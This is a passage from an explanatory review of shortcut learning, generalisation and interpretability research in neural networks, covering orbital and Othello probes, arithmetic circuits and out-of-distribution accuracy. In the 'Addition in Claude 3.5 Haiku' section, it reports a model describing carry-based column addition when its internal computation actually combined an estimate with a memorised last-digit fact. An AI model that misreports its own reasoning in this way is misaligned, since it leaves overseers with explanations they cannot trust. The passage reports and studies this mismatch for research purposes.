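Vafa and colleagues rescale both R-IB and D-IB so that 0 means an uninformative model and 1 a perfect one. Both measures are needed because a network that predicted 1 for every input would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0. Accuracy would not be suitable because several ways of extending a small dataset may be consistent with the states.

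A transformer trained on the five-position line always chose a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the designs did better on lines with fewer positions.

### Good orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to planets. They simulated 10 million sequences of the positions of planets orbiting a sun and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, the average squared error of its one-step predictions was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumed the planets had not moved.

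In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these are continuous, the researchers replaced the random 0s and 1s with random linear functions of the state. For comparison, they fitted an "oracle", a model that received the true state. If the transformer extrapolated from the same state, pairs of inputs that got similar predictions from the oracle should also get similar predictions from the transformer. But the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

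A second experiment tested gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the transformer further to predict forces and then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not even include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a model that had the true state, so the search itself was able to find the law.

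Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas probably mean little, because symbolic regression will return some formula for almost any set of poor predictions. The safer conclusion is that the transformer's force predictions did not follow Newton's law, even though it predicted the orbits accurately.

### Could the network have learned the law?

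The orbits may not have contained enough information. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, because mass increases the force on the planet and its resistance to acceleration in the same proportion. A network given only the path therefore can't infer the planet's mass, which is part of both the state and the formula for the force.

Several of the researchers' controls address the missing information about mass. In the symbolic regression experiment, the training data included two known forces from every test orbit, so the network only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal their relative mass. The probe results were still poor, and the search gave F ∝ m₁/e^r, so the missing information can't explain the whole failure.

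Tests that ask for a rule can have a serious problem when the available evidence fits more than one rule. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) examined a physics benchmark in which models had to predict motion and explain the law behind it. In two of its simulated worlds, no permitted experiment could distinguish the expected law from an alternative. In those worlds, all 15 model results with accurate predictions failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where experiments could identify the law.

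In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the orbital transformer's failure on how Vafa and colleagues encoded its data. The encoding divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more closely related than those for distant ones, and the network never fully learned their order. Without an accurate map of positions, it could not calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

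Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training to make it more robust to its own errors. They then searched the model's internal activity for forces and for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity they could recover from that activity with a linear formula, where 1 means all of it.

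| Positions the network could see | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued along it, as Johannes Kepler might have done. With only two it had to do something closer to Newtonian mechanics, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

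The ellipse method also gave better long-range predictions, so nothing in the training objective favoured Newton's law. Fitting an ellipse is valid for one planet around one sun, but it would fail if a third body pulled the planet off its ellipse. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on whether the task is to predict two-body orbits or to learn gravity.

These results answer part of Vafa and colleagues' challenge by showing that a transformer can represent forces, though in a simpler setting where every sun had the same mass. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether their two-position network would use those forces when learning a new task from a few examples.

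The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbital transformer a "foundation model", a term that normally means a large model trained on a wide range of data. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three such models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and asked for the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt did not label the values to be predicted as forces, so the models may have learned the right law but failed to identify it as the one to apply.

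### What the probe scores mean in Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves almost always chose a legal next move, yet its R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB 0.62. The model was more likely to make the same prediction for two different boards if they allowed the same legal moves. The researchers suggest it had learned just enough about the board to find the legal moves, which was all its training required.

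*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) complicates this conclusion. It found that a simple linear classifier could read the contents of the squares from the internal activity of a different Othello network with 98.6% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues argue that information can be present in a network without guiding how it learns new tasks. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how well their scores measure that guidance.

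The researchers' own data give reason for doubt. On Othello, a transformer without pretraining had an R-IB of 0.71, about the same as the pretrained one, and a better D-IB, 0.84. But when the researchers trained both to tell which player had more tiles on the board, the pretrained network reached 95.6% accuracy and the other only 75.4%. Pretraining had clearly taught the network something useful about the board that the probe scores did not capture.

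Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better on three such tasks. They combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and gave the absolute values of its correlations with accuracy, which were 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. When recalculated from the published scores for all ten networks, the correlations have the same sizes but are all negative, so networks with higher ratios did worse. One untrained network has an extreme ratio of about 23, because its almost arbitrary predictions rarely matched for different boards, but the correlations remain negative without it.

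The Othello scores are therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned. The orbital result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on this ratio and the force experiment included a control that recovered the right law.

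## Evidence from inside the network

Behavioural tests could not show whether the carry errors in long sums came from slips or from combining several estimates. Researchers with access to a network's internal states can examine the calculation itself.

### Reading a state and changing it

When a network processes an input, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. In probing, researchers record the activations for many inputs and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of each input from its activations. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property.

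The network may not use that information, however. Suppose a probe can tell from the activations of a pneumonia classifier which hospital a scan came from. It would succeed even if the later layers ignored the hospital, because the probe isn't part of the network. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. They can replace some activations with zero or an average value, which is called ablation, or with activations from a different input, which is called activation patching. If changing only the information about the hospital changes the diagnosis, the network was using it.

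*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) applied both methods to small transformers that had learned to close brackets in the right order. After "([{", for instance, the curly bracket must close first, so the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but removing this information did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. The networks depended on attention, the part of a transformer that lets one position take in information from others. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

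The random link is an important control because any change to a network's activations might disrupt the network. Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one. Further experiments by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the information about depth helps direct attention, so the networks may have used it in a way that the first intervention did not affect.

### Modular addition by angles

The best-understood example of a learned procedure is addition modulo P, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by P, as on a clock with P hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with P = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the model had to learn from the examples how the numbers were related.

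The network learned to treat numbers as angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The method has four steps:

1. Represent a and b by the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b):

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right.
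4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

For example, 4 + 5 modulo 7 is 2. With k = 1, each unit is 51.4°, so 4 is at 205.7° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and their sines are −0.434 and −0.975. The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of 0.975, which correspond to 102.9°, the position of 2. The table shows the scores for every possible answer.

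| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With 113 numbers, one frequency would barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies. Different wrong answers score almost as high as the right one on different frequencies, so adding the scores makes the right one stand out.

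Nanda and colleagues found sines and cosines throughout the network, but their interventions are stronger evidence that it used them. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing ten directions in the activations that carried the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

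### From memorising to generalising

Before the network used this method, it quickly memorised the training pairs but did badly on new ones, which is overfitting rather than shortcut learning. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's test results hardly changed. But when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from its outputs during this period, its performance on the training pairs got worse by a growing amount. The network was therefore coming to rely on the trigonometric method, even though its test results still looked like those of a network that had only memorised the training pairs. Test accuracy rose only when training removed the memorised answers.

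Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, seems to have driven the change, since the networks did not grok without it or another form of regularisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes grokking to a difference in efficiency between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, where a circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together perform a task.

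The trigonometric method appears in more than one network design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. Networks can also learn modular addition in other ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits, but proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies them.

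### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3 solve problems such as 226 − 68. Each answer was a single token, so the models had to produce it all at once.

In the smaller Llama model, a few parts of the attention layers copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where later layers computed the answer. This circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. High performance required only about 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers.

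Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to particular digits or remainders. Together, such rules can single out an answer. For 226 − 68, the range rule would leave 31 candidates, a rule for results ending in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for results with a remainder of 2 after division by 3 would leave only 158. The actual neurons raise the scores of matching answers instead of eliminating the others.

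Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one pattern. This figure depends partly on their definitions, because they chose the patterns and counted an overlap of 60% as a match. They got better evidence by removing neurons. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and had a smaller effect on other problems. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to a problem also lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

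Problems the model got wrong matched more of these neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, however, the neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Pythia's developers had published versions of the model from different stages of training, and these showed no sign of grokking. The partial rules were already the main source of Pythia's accuracy at the earliest stage when it did arithmetic well, and it gradually acquired more of them.

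### Circles in the same kind of model

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B seem to represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They replaced GPT-J's activations for one number in a sum with values calculated from this description. At its strongest, this had 86% of the effect of inserting the real activations. But they could not find the step that combines the two numbers' angles on the circles, and they suggest that the models may also use other methods.

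The two studies may be describing some of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 looks like a partial rule on its own, but together with neurons for the other nine endings, it could form the circle that repeats every ten.

The interpretability company Goodfire found further evidence of shared structure in Llama 3.1 8B. According to its paper *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), the model uses one group of neurons both for ordinary sums and for questions about days and months. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It works out the sum on each circle separately. When the researchers changed the output of these neurons, the model named a different month. However, they had to make the signal many times stronger than normal, so we can't tell how much it contributes in ordinary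 use.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026) examined whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, solved 75% of multiplication problems as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems, even though the same core neurons were important in all three formats. When the model solved a problem as code or words but failed it as symbols, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors, while copying activations from randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

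Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from using a different circuit. But a probe could decode the answer from some of the layers they copied, so the transplant may have supplied the finished answer. The experiment shows that these neurons can control the answer, but not what went wrong in the failed attempts.

These 2026 studies still used Llama models from 2024. A unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic remains an open problem, according to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026).

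### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) examined how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying 1 and adding the tens. Checking this explanation against the answer would not have revealed that the model had used a different method, because both methods give 95.

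The combined method is exact if the estimate is within 4 of the right answer, since only one number in that range has the right last digit. This is a modest requirement for two-digit numbers. For ten-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be accurate to a few parts in ten billion, so the model would need another way to work out the middle digits.

Some parts of the circuit do transfer to other tasks. Anthropic's researchers found that the same memorised fact about 6 and 9 helped the model predict the year of a journal volume from the volume number. Replacing it with the fact for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

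### Parallel solutions for step-by-step machines

Column addition works through the digits in order, but a transformer processes all the symbols of its input in parallel, with a fixed number of layers. This raises the question of how it can do a task that seems to require many steps. A simple step-by-step machine has a state q, which it updates with each symbol σ according to a rule δ:

q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

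In a light switch, for example, the symbol 1 flips the switch and 0 leaves it alone. If the switch is off at the start, it ends up on when the number of 1s is odd.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can track a machine's state with fewer layers than steps. Each symbol changes the machine's state, and two successive changes can be combined into one. If the network combines neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, it can cover 100 steps in seven rounds. For many machines, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. With the switch, for example, a network can count all the 1s at once and then check whether the total is odd.

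The paper calls any solution with far fewer layers than steps a "shortcut". Such a solution can be correct on every input, so it need not be a shortcut in the sense of a rule that fails when conditions change. However, the solutions that networks learn may be incomplete. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 100 symbols for 19 machines. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. But on the switch task, accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences.

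Counting would explain these errors. A network that counts the 1s still has to learn which totals are odd, and it may learn this separately for each total. Only about 40 in a million random sequences of 100 symbols contain 70 or more 1s, so the network rarely sees such totals in training. Accuracy was lower on totals that were rare in training. But Liu and colleagues did not fully trace the calculation inside these networks, so the main evidence for counting is the pattern of errors.

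An LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time, made no errors on either kind of altered sequence. Transformers trained to output each state in turn and to give more weight to recent symbols did equally well. The transformer design therefore does not rule out a step-by-step solution, although ordinary training did not produce one here.

### Are enough partial rules a procedure?

On one view, a procedure only has to cover a task's whole domain, so a set of partial rules can qualify if together they leave no gaps. Suppose a network has three exact rules, which give a sum's remainder after division by 7, 11 and 13 respectively. No single rule gives the sum, but together they identify every sum from 0 to 1,000. Memorised parts cannot disqualify a method, because column addition also relies on memorised facts.

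On the other view, a procedure differs from a collection of heuristics in its structure. Column addition uses the same facts in every column, and the trigonometric network uses the same five frequencies for every pair of numbers. If these parts work on the inputs we have tested, we have some reason to expect them to work on others. If a model has one rule for results from 150 to 180 and an unrelated rule for results from 180 to 210, success in the first range is little evidence of success in the second.

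Structure can be hard to recognise, though. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent disorder came from analysing the networks with a mathematical tool suited to addition. The right tool reveals a simple pattern, in which the networks turn multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. Some partial rules in language models could also look disordered because of how they were analysed.

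A reusable procedure may not work for every input either. For example, the three remainder rules can't distinguish 1,001 from 0, because they give the same result for both. A table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 would cover every pair of inputs without reusing any computation between them.

Coverage is therefore the better definition of a procedure, but structure is often the only evidence we have that a method covers inputs we can't test. We can sometimes check every input in a finite domain, but we can't do this for addition of any length, so we need to know whether the same parts will keep working. Judged by coverage, the rules in the smaller Llama 3 model are heuristics, because they give wrong answers even within the small range that Nikankin and colleagues tested. If the model always chooses the highest-scoring answer, it makes the same errors every time.

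### Small networks and partial circuits

If a network is small enough, researchers can examine its internals to determine which inputs its procedure handles correctly. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, explained how a one-layer transformer adds numbers digit by digit and why it did badly on one rare kind of sum. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, verified the entire addition algorithm of another small transformer, including how it handles rare cases.

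Nobody has done this for a large language model. *Circuit Tracing* follows the calculation through a replacement model, which approximates some of the original model's parts with ones that are easier to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that this method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. Nikankin and colleagues identified their circuit using only problems the model had answered correctly, so it may leave out parts that cause errors.

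The studies of language models also looked at answers a model gives immediately. Current models can write out intermediate steps or run a program, so they may carry out a procedure over many steps that doesn't appear in the calculation of any single token.

Arithmetic is also easier to study than most tasks where shortcuts cause trouble, because researchers know exactly which quantities to look for. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) measured how strongly individual neurons in image networks depended on spurious features. The networks only partly separated these features from others, and how well they did so varied with their design. Removing the neurons that carry a shortcut could therefore also remove information needed for the intended task.

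## How much of brittle generalisation shortcuts explain

Even if networks often learn shortcuts, shortcuts may not explain most failures on new data, because those failures can have other causes.

### The explanation as an argument

The shortcut account rests on four premises:

1. Several rules fit the training data.
2. Training selects among them by ease of use as well as by predictivity.
3. The selected rule often differs from the intended solution.
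4. A change in the data breaks the feature that the rule depends on, and this causes the failure.

There is strong evidence that several rules fit the same data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50 image networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets random choices such as the starting weights. Each scored about 75.9% on ImageNet, but on average a pair of them gave different answers for 16% of the test pictures, and for 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings.

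Controlled experiments and theorems about simplified networks support the second premise, simplicity bias included, though there is less direct evidence for large current models.

Whether the other two premises hold depends on the case. If the task is to sort pictures by colour, the easiest rule is probably the intended one. A cue such as the portable scanner may still work at a new hospital. If the new hospital differs in its scanners, patients and image quality all at once, a broken cue is only one possible cause of the errors.

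### Is the explanation circular?

Under the behavioural definition, a rule is a shortcut partly because it fails, so blaming a failure on a shortcut is nearly circular. To avoid this, researchers have to name the feature before the test, predict which errors a network relying on it would make, and then change the feature to see whether those errors appear.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added an artificial correlation to medical data. When the correlation was extremely strong in training and reversed in the test, networks with ordinary training did worse than chance. Unfamiliar data alone would not explain that, because a network that could not get any useful information from its input would score at about chance.

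The predicted errors can be more specific. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated realistic pictures of four dog breeds and gave each breed a usual background in training. In one version, most bulldogs stood in a jungle and most corgis in a desert. In the test, each breed appeared only on another breed's usual background, so the corgis stood in the jungle. A network that used only the background would call the corgis bulldogs and get every test picture wrong.

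A ResNet-18 with ordinary training got 66% right, so it must have relied on the dogs for many of its answers. In another version, each pair of breeds shared two backgrounds in training, and the two pairs swapped backgrounds in the test. Accuracy was only 47%. Lynch and colleagues found further evidence in a model's mistakes that it relied on the background. The background caused errors on at most 34% of the pictures in one version and 53% in the other, since some of the errors may be ordinary confusions between breeds.

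The pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues allows a closer estimate because they trained the same kind of network with and without the shortcut. When one hospital had nearly all the pneumonia cases, the network's AUC was 0.258 lower in Indiana than at the training sites. We can divide that gap into three parts by comparing it with the results when pneumonia rates were equal.

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Size |
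|---|---|---|
| The shortcut raised the score at the training sites | 0.899 − 0.739 | 0.160 |
| The shortcut lowered the score in Indiana | 0.732 − 0.641 | 0.091 |
| Gap that remained with equal rates | 0.739 − 0.732 | 0.007 |

The shortcut therefore accounts for nearly the whole gap, but well over half of the gap came from an inflated score at the training sites rather than worse performance in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, and the calculation requires control over the training data, so we can't use it to estimate the share of failures that shortcuts cause in general.

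### Equally good models that fail differently

D'Amour and colleagues argue that many failures come from underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well in distribution but may behave very differently elsewhere.

One of their examples is a model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

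β − 1/D

Data from the early days can reveal this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the share of people infected at the peak depends on the product R = βD:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

With the first pair of values, R is 3 and 30% of people are infected at the peak; with the second, R is 1.4 and the peak is about 4.5%. A forecast based on the wrong pair would fit the early data perfectly but fail on later data. The behavioural definition counts this forecast as a shortcut, even though it uses no feature that is merely correlated with the answer. This is a reason to reserve the shortcut explanation for cases where researchers can identify such a feature.

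The 50 ResNet-50s show the same problem in image recognition. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions, and a network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Average accuracy also fell, from 75.9% to 19.7%. The choice of seed can explain differences of a few points between networks, but not most of the 56-point drop they all shared. That drop may have come from a common shortcut, the loss of visible detail, or both.

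Underspecification can also determine how much a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, differing only in their random seeds, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they had learned to use gender to quite different degrees. The researchers measured how closely each version's preference for "he" or "she" with a given occupation followed the actual share of women in it, and the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

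D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which a network needs the shortcut to get the best in-distribution score. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the pictures did not show, so the most accurate rule for those pictures would use the ink. We expect retraining with a new seed to produce the same fault. If the core feature is enough by itself, as it is for stars and moons, a different seed may produce a better rule.

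### Content that was missing from training

A network can also fail because the new data is unlike anything it was trained on. In PACS, a standard benchmark, networks train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and are then tested on sketches. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) points out that in benchmarks like this, a picture's style does not correlate with its class. Pencil lines are no more typical of dogs than of guitars, so they do not point to a particular wrong answer the way a jungle does in a picture of a corgi.

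The two causes can still combine, as when a network that relies on fur has to recognise a cat in a line drawing. To separate them, researchers could add fur to the drawings, or compare the network with one also trained on drawings of other objects.

New test sets may also contain harder pictures. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) calculated a confusion score for each picture from the probabilities that networks assigned to each class. Out-of-distribution sets had higher average scores, which the paper identifies as a major source of the fall in accuracy. But it attributes some of the confusion to misleading cues, such as a sea background that suggests a ship. So a picture with a high score may be hard in itself, or hard only for a network that relies on backgrounds.

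Models trained on huge collections from the internet may have already seen the kinds of material used to test how they generalise. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated and that the benchmarks are too easy for CLIP, possibly because of domain contamination. If CLIP has already seen many sketches, its success on sketches is weak evidence about how it would handle an unfamiliar style.

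Some failures don't involve a wrong rule. For example, o3 gave the intended rule for a grid puzzle shown as a picture but produced the wrong grid.

### When both accuracies rise together

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy often do better on other data too, which seems to count against the shortcut account. If networks often succeed through shortcuts, we might expect those with the best in-distribution scores to do worst elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and compared each model's accuracy on an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution test set. After a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the results often fell almost exactly on a rising straight line.

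| Training data | New test data | Models | Variation explained by the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new collection of the same kind | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |

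Training for longer, using more data or changing network size moved models along the line but not off it. Tissue images from a new hospital were an exception. Models that scored 95% at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one.

A rising line does not mean that accuracy survives the change, since models can all lose many points and keep the same order. It also doesn't rule out shortcuts, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a model takes a share s of its answers from a cue and the rest from the core feature, which gives the right answer with probability c in both tests. The cue is right with probability p in distribution and q out of distribution. The two accuracies are

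A_in = sp + (1 − s)c

A_out = sq + (1 − s)c

In the table, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1.

| Model | Share from the cue (s) | Accuracy of the core feature (c) | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 75% | 35% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 | 85% | 45% |
| E | 1 | not used | 90% | 10% |

Models A and B rely equally on the cue and differ only in how well they use the core feature. B is better on both tests, although each loses 40 points because of the cue. Models C, D and E differ in how much they rely on the cue, and the one with the best in-distribution score does worst on the new data.

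Increasing s changes in-distribution accuracy in proportion to p − c and out-of-distribution accuracy in proportion to q − c. The two accuracies therefore move in opposite directions only if q < c < p, meaning that the cue is more accurate than the model's use of the core feature in distribution and less accurate out of distribution. Strong shortcuts that meet this condition should break the rising line if models differ enough in how much they use them. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that this combination was rare in their comparisons, but don't show how much the models relied on shortcuts that they all shared.

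### Falling lines in real data

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies, because of the models they chose, missed cases where out-of-distribution performance falls as in-distribution performance rises. Different network designs often have similar biases, so testing many designs may not produce much variation in how much models rely on a cue.

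The researchers returned to the tissue images with ten pretrained networks, retraining the last layer of each with ten random seeds. They tested the results after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within nearly every pretrained network, models with higher accuracy at the training hospitals tended to do worse at the new one. Accuracy at the training hospitals varied little, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers added models trained to rely on different features. It disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models from the last pass.

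Teney and colleagues also found falling patterns in four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where the test reverses the usual pairing of bird and background. Another contained summaries of research papers from different periods, which a model had to sort by subject. Nobody had built a reversed cue into those summaries, so falling patterns also occur outside artificial tests.

They link each pattern to a likely cause. A rising line suggests a mild change in the data. Widely varying results among equally good models suggest underspecification, and uniformly low results suggest a change too severe for any of the models. A falling line suggests that doing well on the training distribution conflicts with doing well elsewhere. The first link may not always hold, because the accuracies of models A and B rise together under a severe change.

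### Wrong labels

Errors in the training labels can reverse the relationship between a network's accuracy on data like its training data and its accuracy on data unlike it. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to say whether a coloured digit was below five, with colour as a partly reliable cue. They gave some training examples the wrong label and trained until the networks fitted every example. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were.

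They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks and satellite images in which the region was correlated with the type of object. Without wrong labels, the line rose even though the shortcut was present. With a noise rate of 50%, far higher than expected in a carefully labelled dataset, the line fell for networks that fitted all the training labels. It still rose, though less clearly, for the others, for instance those the researchers had stopped training early.

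To fit a wrong label, a network has to use features that have nothing to do with the right answer. Sanyal and colleagues proved for linear models that many small weights on such features can add up to a large error. Suppose a model has 1,000 irrelevant features with weights of size 0.01, and new conditions shift each feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score for the right class. The score falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5, enough to reverse a correct answer that had a margin of 3. With 100 such features, the score would fall by 0.5 and the answer would stay correct.

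The theorem assumes that the shift opposes the model's weights overall. If the shift's direction were unrelated to the weights, most of the changes would cancel out. When some labels were wrong in the researchers' linear simulations, more data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because the model had more errors to memorise.

Wrong labels can also make a network more likely to learn a shortcut. If a quarter of the labels in a two-class digit task are wrong, a network that reads every digit correctly will match only 75% of the labels. A colour that matches 80% of the labels, errors included, then predicts them better than the digit does. Label noise therefore causes some failures independently of shortcuts, and others by leading the network to learn one.

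### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

A rising line may also mean that the shortcut still worked on the test data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a change in the data reveals that a model relies on a misleading feature, and proves that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the main requirement is that the misleading correlation reverses or becomes weak enough in the new data. This matches the condition that q must be below c.

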